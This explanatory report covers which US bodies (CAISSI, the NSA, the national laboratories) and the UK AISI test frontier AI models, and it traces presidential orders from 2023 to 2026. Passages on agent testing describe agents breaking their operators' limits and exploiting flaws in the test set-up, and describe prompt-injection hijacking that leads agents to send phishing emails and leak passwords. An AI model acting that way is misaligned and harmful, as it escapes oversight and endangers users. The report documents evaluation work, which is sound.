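# Who should assess frontier AI models: intelligence agencies, national laboratories or AI safety institutes

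## What assessing a frontier model involves and which bodies do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them, and since 2023 governments have run their own tests on them, largely because a model that can repair software or plan a chemical synthesis can also help someone break into a network or make a weapon. In the United States, the testers work in several departments. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small civilian office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, has a centre for AI security. The Energy Department owns the national laboratories,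 some of which design nuclear weapons. Britain gave the work to one civilian body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Officials, companies and outside experts disagree about which kind of body should lead.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, with a stated method and result. "Assessment" is a looser word, and people who argue over who should do it often mean different tasks by it.

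### Four questions under one word

The simplest of these jobs is to find out what a model can do. A tester sets tasks and scores the answers, and another tester with the same tasks could check the score. Scale AI, a company that sells AI data and testing, built one such set of tasks with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, all of which have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half the questions right, and the best got about 67%.

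Testers also try to measure what an attacker could do with the model. They use "uplift" to mean the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 novices finish a laboratory procedure using only a search engine, and 25 of another 100 finish it with a model's help. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of two and a half, and how alarming the result sounds depends on which figure is used. A researcher at Scale told FedScoop that the team wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get in chemistry. A score on 600 questions is only indirect evidence of that, because it measures the model and not a person using it. Even a good trial with volunteers doesn't show whether a real group with bad intentions has the same skills, materials and patience. Intelligence agencies may know something about that, but other bodies probably don't.

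Governments also want to know how foreign models compare with domestic ones. Some foreign developers publish their models for anyone to download, so testers can run the same tasks on them. When a foreign company or army keeps a model private, the evidence has to come from intelligence work. CAISSI already has part of this job. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the AI Action Plan, a 2025 Trump administration policy document, gave the centre seventeen tasks, including national security evaluations and analysis of global competition in AI.

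Test results alone cannot settle whether a model is safe enough to release, because two people can accept the same score and disagree about how much risk the benefit justifies or who should bear it. The news agency AP drew a comparison with cars in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* in November 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards, so it both measures and decides. CAISSI, by contrast, works under voluntary agreements. President Trump asked the leading AI companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing", and at the federal level the companies still decide for themselves when a model is ready.

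### How a government test runs

A test begins with an access agreement, because the tester needs the developer's cooperation to see a model before its release. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that they cover testing before and after public release. Testing after release matters because users find new uses for a model and developers keep changing it. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, some on unreleased models. The weakness of a voluntary agreement is that a company can narrow it or leave it. AP noted that AI companies can do the same with the private evaluation firms they hire.

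The developer then supplies the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a released model refuse dangerous requests. A tester who meets a refusal learns nothing about what the model knows, and an attacker may find a way round the refusal or steal the model, so the version with fewer safeguards shows roughly the worst case. To assess the product the public will get, the tester has to run the tasks again with the safeguards on. The two results may differ by more or less than one would hope. In Scale's chemistry test, models often recognised that a question had harmful uses and answered it anyway. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

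Testers also need tasks, and they keep good ones private because a model may have seen published questions during its training, in which case its score reflects memory. Scale's head of policy gave this as a reason for governments to own their tests. Question sets are the easier kind of task. Many models now work as agents, carrying out long chains of steps with tools such as a web browser, and a tester who checks only the end result can miss what happened on the way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake in an earlier step. In his view, there is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

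Testers of AI agents also have to check what a model tends to do without instructions. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, published joint guidance on this. According to a post in the National Law Review, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. An action counts as instructed if an adversary caused it, for instance by hiding commands in a document that the agent reads. When an agent breaks out of its limits, testers therefore have to find out why before they can classify the failure.

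The voluntary guidance also covers how to run the test safely, because an agent with hacking skills may attack systems outside the exercise. The agencies advise evaluators to give agents the least access that the task needs, to discard machines after one use, and to let network traffic out only through a monitored gateway. They also tell evaluators to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

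Scores mean little without a human standard to compare them with. Experts write or check the answer key, and testers compare the model's performance with that of specialists or of novices working without the model. Experts also judge how dangerous a correct answer would be. In the chemistry test, PhD-level reviewers checked the questions, and the models rated how serious the questions were considerably differently from the experts.

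The last step is a report, which may go to other agencies or to the developer, who can still fix problems before release. A public version usually has to leave out details, because a full account of how a tester got a working attack out of a model would also show others how to get one.

### When the tester needs secrets

Whether the tester needs classified knowledge depends on the subject. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where it is needed. US law treats information about their design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, so few people are allowed to know the correct answers to a test on the subject. If a model confidently describes a warhead component, a physicist without a security clearance cannot tell whether the description is right, and a wrong one gives a bomb-maker little help. Sharing the results is also sensitive, because a tester who tells the developer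 which answers are correct has confirmed a secret.

Most hacking tasks need none of this. The tester sets up a computer with a known flaw, hides a file on it and gives the model a time limit, and anyone can see whether the model retrieves the file. Secret information matters in the less common tests of whether a model can beat the defences of a particular military system, or find flaws that an agency knows about and has not made public. Trump's Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 relies on a secret benchmark of this sort, which the NSA uses to decide which models count as frontier models, as heise online reported in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

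Chemistry and biology fall somewhere between. Much of the relevant knowledge is in journals and textbooks, and reviewers with doctorates can mark answers about synthesis. The production knowledge gained by old state weapons programmes is harder to obtain.

CAISI's official task is to lead unclassified evaluations, but its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts. A civilian tester can therefore use classified information if the agencies that hold it cooperate.

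### Mandate and capacity

A body's mandate is what a law, an order or a minister has told it to do. Its capacity is the staff, money, computers, secret knowledge and model access it has for doing so. One can change quickly without the other, as happened at CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact within the US government for testing, and as the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks. According to AP, the centre got a new director in April 2026, who lost the job within days. The successor resigned after a few months and other staff left. In November the head of NIST was still filling in, and no one had narrowed the centre's broad mandate.

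Arguments about who should lead often fail to separate capacity from mandate. An agency may already have the experts (capacity) without the president having given it the job (mandate), or the reverse. A government can fix either gap if it wants to.

### The bodies and their names

The table gives the position in November 2026.

| Present name | Parent department | Founded | Earlier names | Kind of work |
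|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | US Commerce Department, inside NIST | Announced November 2023, at work from 2024 | US AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Unclassified evaluations, agreements with developers, voluntary standards |
| Super Intelligence Security Center | US Defense Department, inside the NSA | 2023 | AI Security Center | Security of AI systems, guidance for industry, knowledge of foreign threats |
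| National laboratories | US Energy Department; the weapons laboratories through its National Nuclear Security Administration | From 1943 (Los Alamos) | None relevant here | Nuclear weapons science, supercomputing, tests that need nuclear secrets |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Tests before and after release, research on AI risks |

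NIST describes CAISSI as a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director, but its reporting lines changed in the autumn of 2026. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to have three senior CAISSI officials report to two White House officials. In November AP wrote that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The national laboratories do more than test models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, describes a plan to join their supercomputers and data in one research platform. That gives them great computing power, but for a purpose other than checking commercial models.

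The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, does not belong in the table because it does no testing. Jay Clayton, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Eastern Eye reported that its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others, and to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role.

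The names have changed so often that older documents can seem to describe bodies that no longer exist. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described that change as a turn away from "safety". Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US centre took its present name, which includes "Super Intelligence", in the autumn of 2026. This last change seems to affect only the wording. SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, reproduced the 2025 list of the centre's duties, and the passage on voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations is the same in the current list except that "SI" replaces "AI".

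MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump began promoting the new term at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". On 29 September he signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Earlier regulations, presidential actions and contracts keep their wording, so Order 14409 still uses the term "artificial intelligence". NIST had changed its general web page on AI by 30 September.

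The order did not change the legal definition. Its full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, uses "Super Intelligence" for whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence. That statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, which on a plain reading includes spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new definition for Congress. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human beings in every intellectual field, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* pointed out. A US agency that writes in late 2026 that it has evaluated an "SI system" is not claiming that the model is superintelligent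 in that sense.

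## How US presidential orders divided the work, 2023–2026

US presidents have used orders and memoranda to decide which agency tests frontier models, and they or their successors can replace these documents with a signature. Biden issued two that deal with testing. Trump has cancelled both and issued two of his own, one covering only hacking and the other dealing mostly with the government's own use of AI. As of late 2026, the president has therefore not publicly assigned several kinds of test to any agency.

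### Company reports, then government tests

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 left most testing to the companies. The *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (White House, 2023) told the Commerce Secretary to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and the results of their own red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Biden's and Trump's later documents on testing do not oblige developers in general to hand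 anything over.

Biden mostly gave the agencies preparatory work. NIST had to write guidelines for red-teaming. The Energy Department had to build tools for detecting outputs that could pose nuclear, biological, chemical or other hazards. Homeland Security had to study how AI might help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and report to the president. Biden did not tell any of them to test each new model before release.

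In October 2024, Biden divided the government's own testing by subject and secrecy. His National Security Memorandum 25 made the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, the primary point of contact with developers and the lead on voluntary unclassified testing before release. The institute was to test for risks from hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", roughly what a model can do when it acts by itself. Where appropriate, it also had to look at risks to privacy, civil rights and free expression. Only nuclear risk went to another agency, the Energy Department.

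Classified testing went to the agencies that hold the classified information. The NSA centre had 120 days to develop a quick way to test whether a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department, acting mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), took nuclear and radiological risks, which include "dirty bombs" that spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Its instructions were the most detailed, requiring it to set up facilities for classified and unclassified tests, keep a set of automated tests up to date, have experts probe models by hand, and work out how to move a company's model into those facilities legally and securely. NNSA had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make it more dangerous.

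Biden named no lead agency for classified tests of AI models on chemical and biological weapons. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to write a roadmap for them, and the Energy Department had 270 days to start a pilot project with suitable facilities. The roadmap had to address the risk that outsiders could mistake secret tests on weapons biology for work on the weapons themselves, which may explain some of the caution.

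Two further provisions put the civilian institute at the centre of the arrangement, even for tests it could not run. Any agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute was responsible for telling the developer. But when an agency was considering a model for national security work, Biden had that agency do the evaluation instead of the institute.

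The testing in Biden's memorandum depended on companies' consent and on the next administration. The memorandum asked the institute to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, "subject to private sector cooperation". Biden left office less than 90 days after he signed it, and the shortest deadline for any of the testing work was 120 days, so all of the deadlines fell under his successor.

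### What survived into 2025

Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. Soon after taking office, he also ordered senior officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). He did not formally cancel the 2024 memorandum until June 2026, so it formally remained in effect for more than a year after his administration had rejected the policy behind it.

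The AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the civilian centre in the lead. The centre had seventeen tasks in the plan, and for those that were national security evaluations it was to work with agencies that had expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The plan only recommended policies and had less legal force than an order, but the Commerce Department described the centre's role in much the same way. A developer in early 2026 would still have faced roughly the division of work that Biden had drawn up.

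### Order 14409, clause by clause

On 2 June 2026, Trump gave three departments 60 days to set up a new testing process, in section 3 of Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The departments were the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) acting through the NSA Director, and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

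The three lead departments had to consult three officials: the White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; and the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST. The lead departments can overrule Commerce, and the order does not name CAISI or the Energy Department. The lead departments may coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", so they could bring in a national laboratory but don't have to.

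Under clause (a), the three departments build and maintain a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also work out the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. Commerce and NIST are not among those listed for consultation, so NIST helps shape the test but has no guaranteed say in where the threshold is set.

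The order is unclear about what the NSA Director determines. Read literally, it has the Director determine the threshold, while a different clause deals with whether a particular model passes it. In practice the difference may be small, since whoever sets a secret threshold is also best placed to apply it. The departments are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn how its model did, but the order does not give it a right to know.

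Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework that the departments design with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together. The conditions on access include confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and precautions against insider threats.

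The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. If a developer planned to give a new model to selected banks and utilities on 1 March and to everyone in April, the government could have it from 30 January. Its testers would have more than a month before the public release if the developer let them continue after 1 March. The government's help with choosing partners may matter as much as the testing, because it gives officials a say in who can use a powerful hacking tool first.

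Under clause (c), the section does not authorise compulsory licensing or any requirement to get approval before releasing a model. Congress could still require licences, and officials could still use their powers under other laws.

An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access, longer than the signed order allows, according to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser on AI, raised concerns. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of those consulted. This was a small gain for Commerce, because the draft already named the director of NIST, who works for the Commerce Secretary. A BGR managing director concluded that Sacks had won the delay but "lost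 the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities. The 2024 memorandum still assigned nuclear, chemical and biological tests when Trump signed the order, but those assignments ended four days later.

### The June memorandum

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance on 6 June (the date Klare gives) and issued a new memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster. The Commerce Secretary is not among its recipients, and the text mentions neither Commerce nor CAISSI.

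The memorandum gave the NSA Director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI used in national security. It gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the intelligence director and the NSA centre the same deadline to form partnerships that would help willing companies protect their most advanced technology from theft. These partnerships may include joint red-teaming and shared intelligence about threats. The memorandum also calls for a plan for an "AI test range", if Congress provides the money, and directs the intelligence director to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI.

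Trump also told agencies to cancel contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include testing, so a company could lose its government business and still have its models tested.

CAISI's absence from the new memorandum did less damage to its position than the cancellation of the 2024 memorandum. The new text is mainly about which AI the military and intelligence agencies should use, and Biden had also kept the civilian centre out of those decisions. The omission did not stop the agencies from working together, since NIST and the NSA issued the joint guidance on loss of control with CISA in October. The cancellation, however, took away CAISI's presidential mandate to lead unclassified testing and its right to see other agencies' results within 30 days. The Energy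 Department also lost its written order to test models for nuclear risk, but its expertise and its legal control over nuclear secrets did not depend on that order.

Officials may have filled these gaps in secret. Trump's memorandum calls for a classified annex within 90 days, by early September. The annex may give instructions to the Energy Department or another agency, but the public cannot check.

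### The argument over who should lead

Most of what the public knows about the dispute behind these documents comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Models that could carry out cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos, had disrupted the administration's hands-off policy. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in evaluations, and the June order was a win for them. Bessent's role may explain why the Treasury, which has no obvious expertise in testing AI, comes first among the three lead departments.

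Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence. They thought that the order had given a new group work that CAISSI was already doing. OpenAI discussed with officials the importance of preserving CAISSI's power, and in the week of the order it published a policy proposal to give the centre more money and responsibility. Sacks warned that an overzealous testing process, whoever ran it, could slow down releases. A White House spokeswoman played down any rift, saying that "the entire administration is working closely together".

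The text of the order fits the anonymous accounts of a turf war, though such accounts deserve some caution because their sources usually belong to one side. The order puts Cairncross on both of its consultation lists and NIST on only one. The article also reports that officials told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, and that the White House had it take down the announcement of its May testing agreements. CAISSI continued to evaluate models internally.

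OpenAI's support for CAISI is also, on its own, weak evidence of which tester would find more problems. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration, and a developer may prefer a tester it knows to security officials who might delay a release. OpenAI could still be right about the centre's skill.

### What is known of the August framework

The departments finished the voluntary framework at about the deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework would test the hacking capabilities of advanced US models. The official cited in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave no details of the framework's contents.

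Later statements added little. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 August that the NSA was taking a key role in the programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Access to "all" models seems to go beyond the order, since the 30-day access applies only to covered models. But a developer may ask whether any model is covered, and officials can only answer by testing it, so the NSA would probably see models below the threshold too.

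The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is directly relevant to the UK AISI, which tests American companies' models before release.

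Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which seems to contradict clause (c). The case for the phrase rests on events between June and August. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that officials used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks, and the government has not published how it chose the approved organisations. De Mooy thinks companies complied because resisting would probably have been worse for them. If she is right, a developer that declines the voluntary scheme has reason to expect pressure by other means. Her account does not show that officials threatened anyone over the framework.

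De Mooy accepts that a review before release is reasonable but objects to its secrecy. Export rules have long published the encryption strength, in bits, at which controls begin, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She proposes an equivalent public threshold for AI. This would be harder to write because, unlike the number of bits in an encryption key, a model's measured hacking skill depends on which tasks the tester sets, and those tasks are secret. A rough public screen might still work, as long as nobody treated it as the full test.

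### Later orders and bills in Congress

Trump's later actions have not reassigned the testing. The autumn order on "Super Intelligence" changed names, and the Super Intelligence Force only coordinates. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the accord, which came just before the Force, relies on independent auditors to assess whether systems work as their designers intended. The accord therefore adds private auditors but does not settle which agency leads.

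Several members of Congress want to settle the matter by law, in different ways. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give CAISSI a legal basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would protect the centre from changes like the one Trump made in June, when he ended its written role in a single line.

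The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would make the NSA's review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Commerce would write the regulations in coordination with the NSA and the Defense Department, and developers would have to give the NSA their models before release and again after major changes. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. It would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would reverse the two main features of Order 14409, which is voluntary and covers only cyber risks.

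Congress often attaches unrelated measures to the annual defence authorisation act, so the fiscal year 2027 version was an obvious place to add provisions on model testing. The House passed its text, but a Senate vote on 14 July to begin debate failed 50 to 46. The provisions that have drawn the most attention do not concern model testing. Business groups want the final act to extend a law on sharing information about cyber threats, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a push to add limits on chip sales to China.

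As of 1 December the defence act was not final and none of these bills had become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the new members take their seats in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so Obernolte, Gottheimer and Lawler would have to reintroduce theirs.

The table compares the assignments in the October 2024 memorandum with the public position on 1 December 2026.

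| Task | October 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact with developers on testing | AI Safety Institute (now CAISSI) | CAISSI, by NIST's description; the order's framework is a second channel, with the NSA in a key role |
| Unclassified tests before release | AI Safety Institute | CAISSI, under the 2025 Action Plan; neither June 2026 text names it |
| Classified cyber tests | NSA centre, coordinating with the institute | Treasury, NSA and CISA build the benchmark; the NSA Director makes the determination |
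| Nuclear and radiological tests | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | No body named in the June 2026 texts |
| Classified chemical and biological tests | No lead; a roadmap by three bodies and an Energy Department pilot | No body named in the June 2026 texts |
| Tests of AI for the government's own national security use | The agency that wants to use it | Methods from the NSA Director and the Director of National Intelligence |
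| Collecting other agencies' results | AI Safety Institute, within 30 days | No public rule |

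## The case for a civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department

Supporters of a civilian lead want AI developers to deal with one office in Washington whose main business is measurement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named CAISI industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial models. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

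OpenAI asked policymakers in the summer of 2026 to give the centre more money and support, and the House Science Committee backed Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law. Some policy researchers also favour civilian experts. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would run such institutions in the public interest.

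### Why a developer might trust a measurement agency

When a developer hands over an unreleased model, its trade secrets could leak, or the government could use what it learns against the company. The second risk is fairly low with NIST, because it doesn't regulate companies, prosecute them or intercept anyone's communications. A company can show NIST's scientists a dangerous failure without disclosing it to a regulator. As a measurement agency, NIST also has no use of its own for a model that finds software flaws, while an intelligence agency might.

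This argument's weak point is that NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which does have enforcement powers. Commerce imposed export restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* links them to a dispute over the company's models and the Pentagon, not to a CAISI test. Even so, the same secretary oversees the testers and the export officials, so a developer has to trust him to keep their work separate.

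NIST also lists among CAISSI's tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This duty is in tension with neutral measurement, because the centre tests American companies' models and also speaks up for those companies abroad. That may be one reason the companies like it. The duty doesn't prove that the centre's results are biased, but it gives outsiders a reason to check whether CAISSI ever publishes anything unwelcome to American industry.

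A stronger argument is that a civilian centre can work on testing methods. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, describes projects at the centre that include checking whether benchmarks are statistically valid, studying how far one AI model can be trusted to mark another's answers, and writing a technical report on how to estimate uncertainty. An agency whose job is to act on the results may not have much time for this work, which is needed to judge how much a score means.

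Some advocates want a civilian lead because they worry about what security officials would ignore. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. In a 2024 memorandum, Biden asked CAISI to look at privacy and civil rights where appropriate, but its present mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Addressing Toh's concern would mean widening the centre's mandate as well as keeping it in the lead.

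### What the developers agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the centre in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. By then the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. The agreements provide for testing models before and after release, joint research, and sharing information that leads to "voluntary product improvements", so developers decide whether to fix any problems the centre finds.

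NIST reported more than 40 evaluations but did not list them. The total shows that companies keep cooperating, but not how thorough the tests were, because a few days of automated questions and a long exercise with human experts would each count as one evaluation.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, shows what reduced safeguards meant in one later set of tests. It compares GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which CAISI tested with their system-level safeguards switched off. These are separate filters that a company runs around a model, for instance to block a dangerous request before the model sees it. The refusals that the companies had trained into the models stayed in place. A model could therefore still decline a task it was able to do, and an attacker who stole the model and trained the refusals out might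 get more from it than CAISI measured.

### How the TRAINS Taskforce works

Supporters say the centre can bring in other agencies, in answer to the complaint that NIST's scientists don't know enough about weapons or spies. It does this mainly through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which it set up in November 2024 with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the National Institutes of Health. The NSA and several national laboratories were among the first participants.

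CAISSI convenes the group and holds the agreements with the developers. Evaluators from other agencies may join its tests, and they regularly give it feedback. If CAISSI wants to know whether a new model helps with a dangerous piece of biology, for example, it gets the model under its own agreement. Specialists from another department can then help write the tasks or judge the answers without their department having to negotiate with the company. In a classified test, the specialists could in principle use secret knowledge too.

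The arrangement saves the developer from dealing with half a dozen agencies, but it depends on those agencies cooperating voluntarily. CAISI can invite the NSA to a test but cannot require it to take part. Order 14409 has since given the NSA a direct route to developers for cyber testing, so it needs the taskforce less. CAISI still has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, according to an October Reuters report.

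### The 2025 test of DeepSeek

CAISI's published work on Chinese models is the best public evidence of its skill. The AI Action Plan directed it to study such models, and on 30 September 2025 it reported on three from DeepSeek, whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, and had built the private ones with universities and other federal agencies.

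DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without the company's permission or an intelligence source. It ran the models on its own machines instead of through DeepSeek's online service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models, on almost all of the 13 benchmarks that measured performance, and the gap was widest in hacking and software engineering. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a December 2025 report on another Chinese model, gives scores for eight benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

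| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Attacking software with known flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking competition exercises | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Academic knowledge in several languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
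| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The models scored similarly on academic knowledge, but DeepSeek was far behind in hacking, with 40% on Cybench against GPT-5's 73.5%. Of these American models, only gpt-oss can be downloaded by anyone, like DeepSeek's models, and V3.1 beat it on six of the eight benchmarks. Lutnick said of the report that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That fairly describes the hacking scores, but a company choosing a free model to run on its own computers could reasonably have drawn a different conclusion from the other results.

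CAISSI also tested how well AI agents resist hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In CAISSI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' passwords. NIST's summary gives only the ratio and not the underlying rates, so readers can't tell from it whether hijacking was common or rare.

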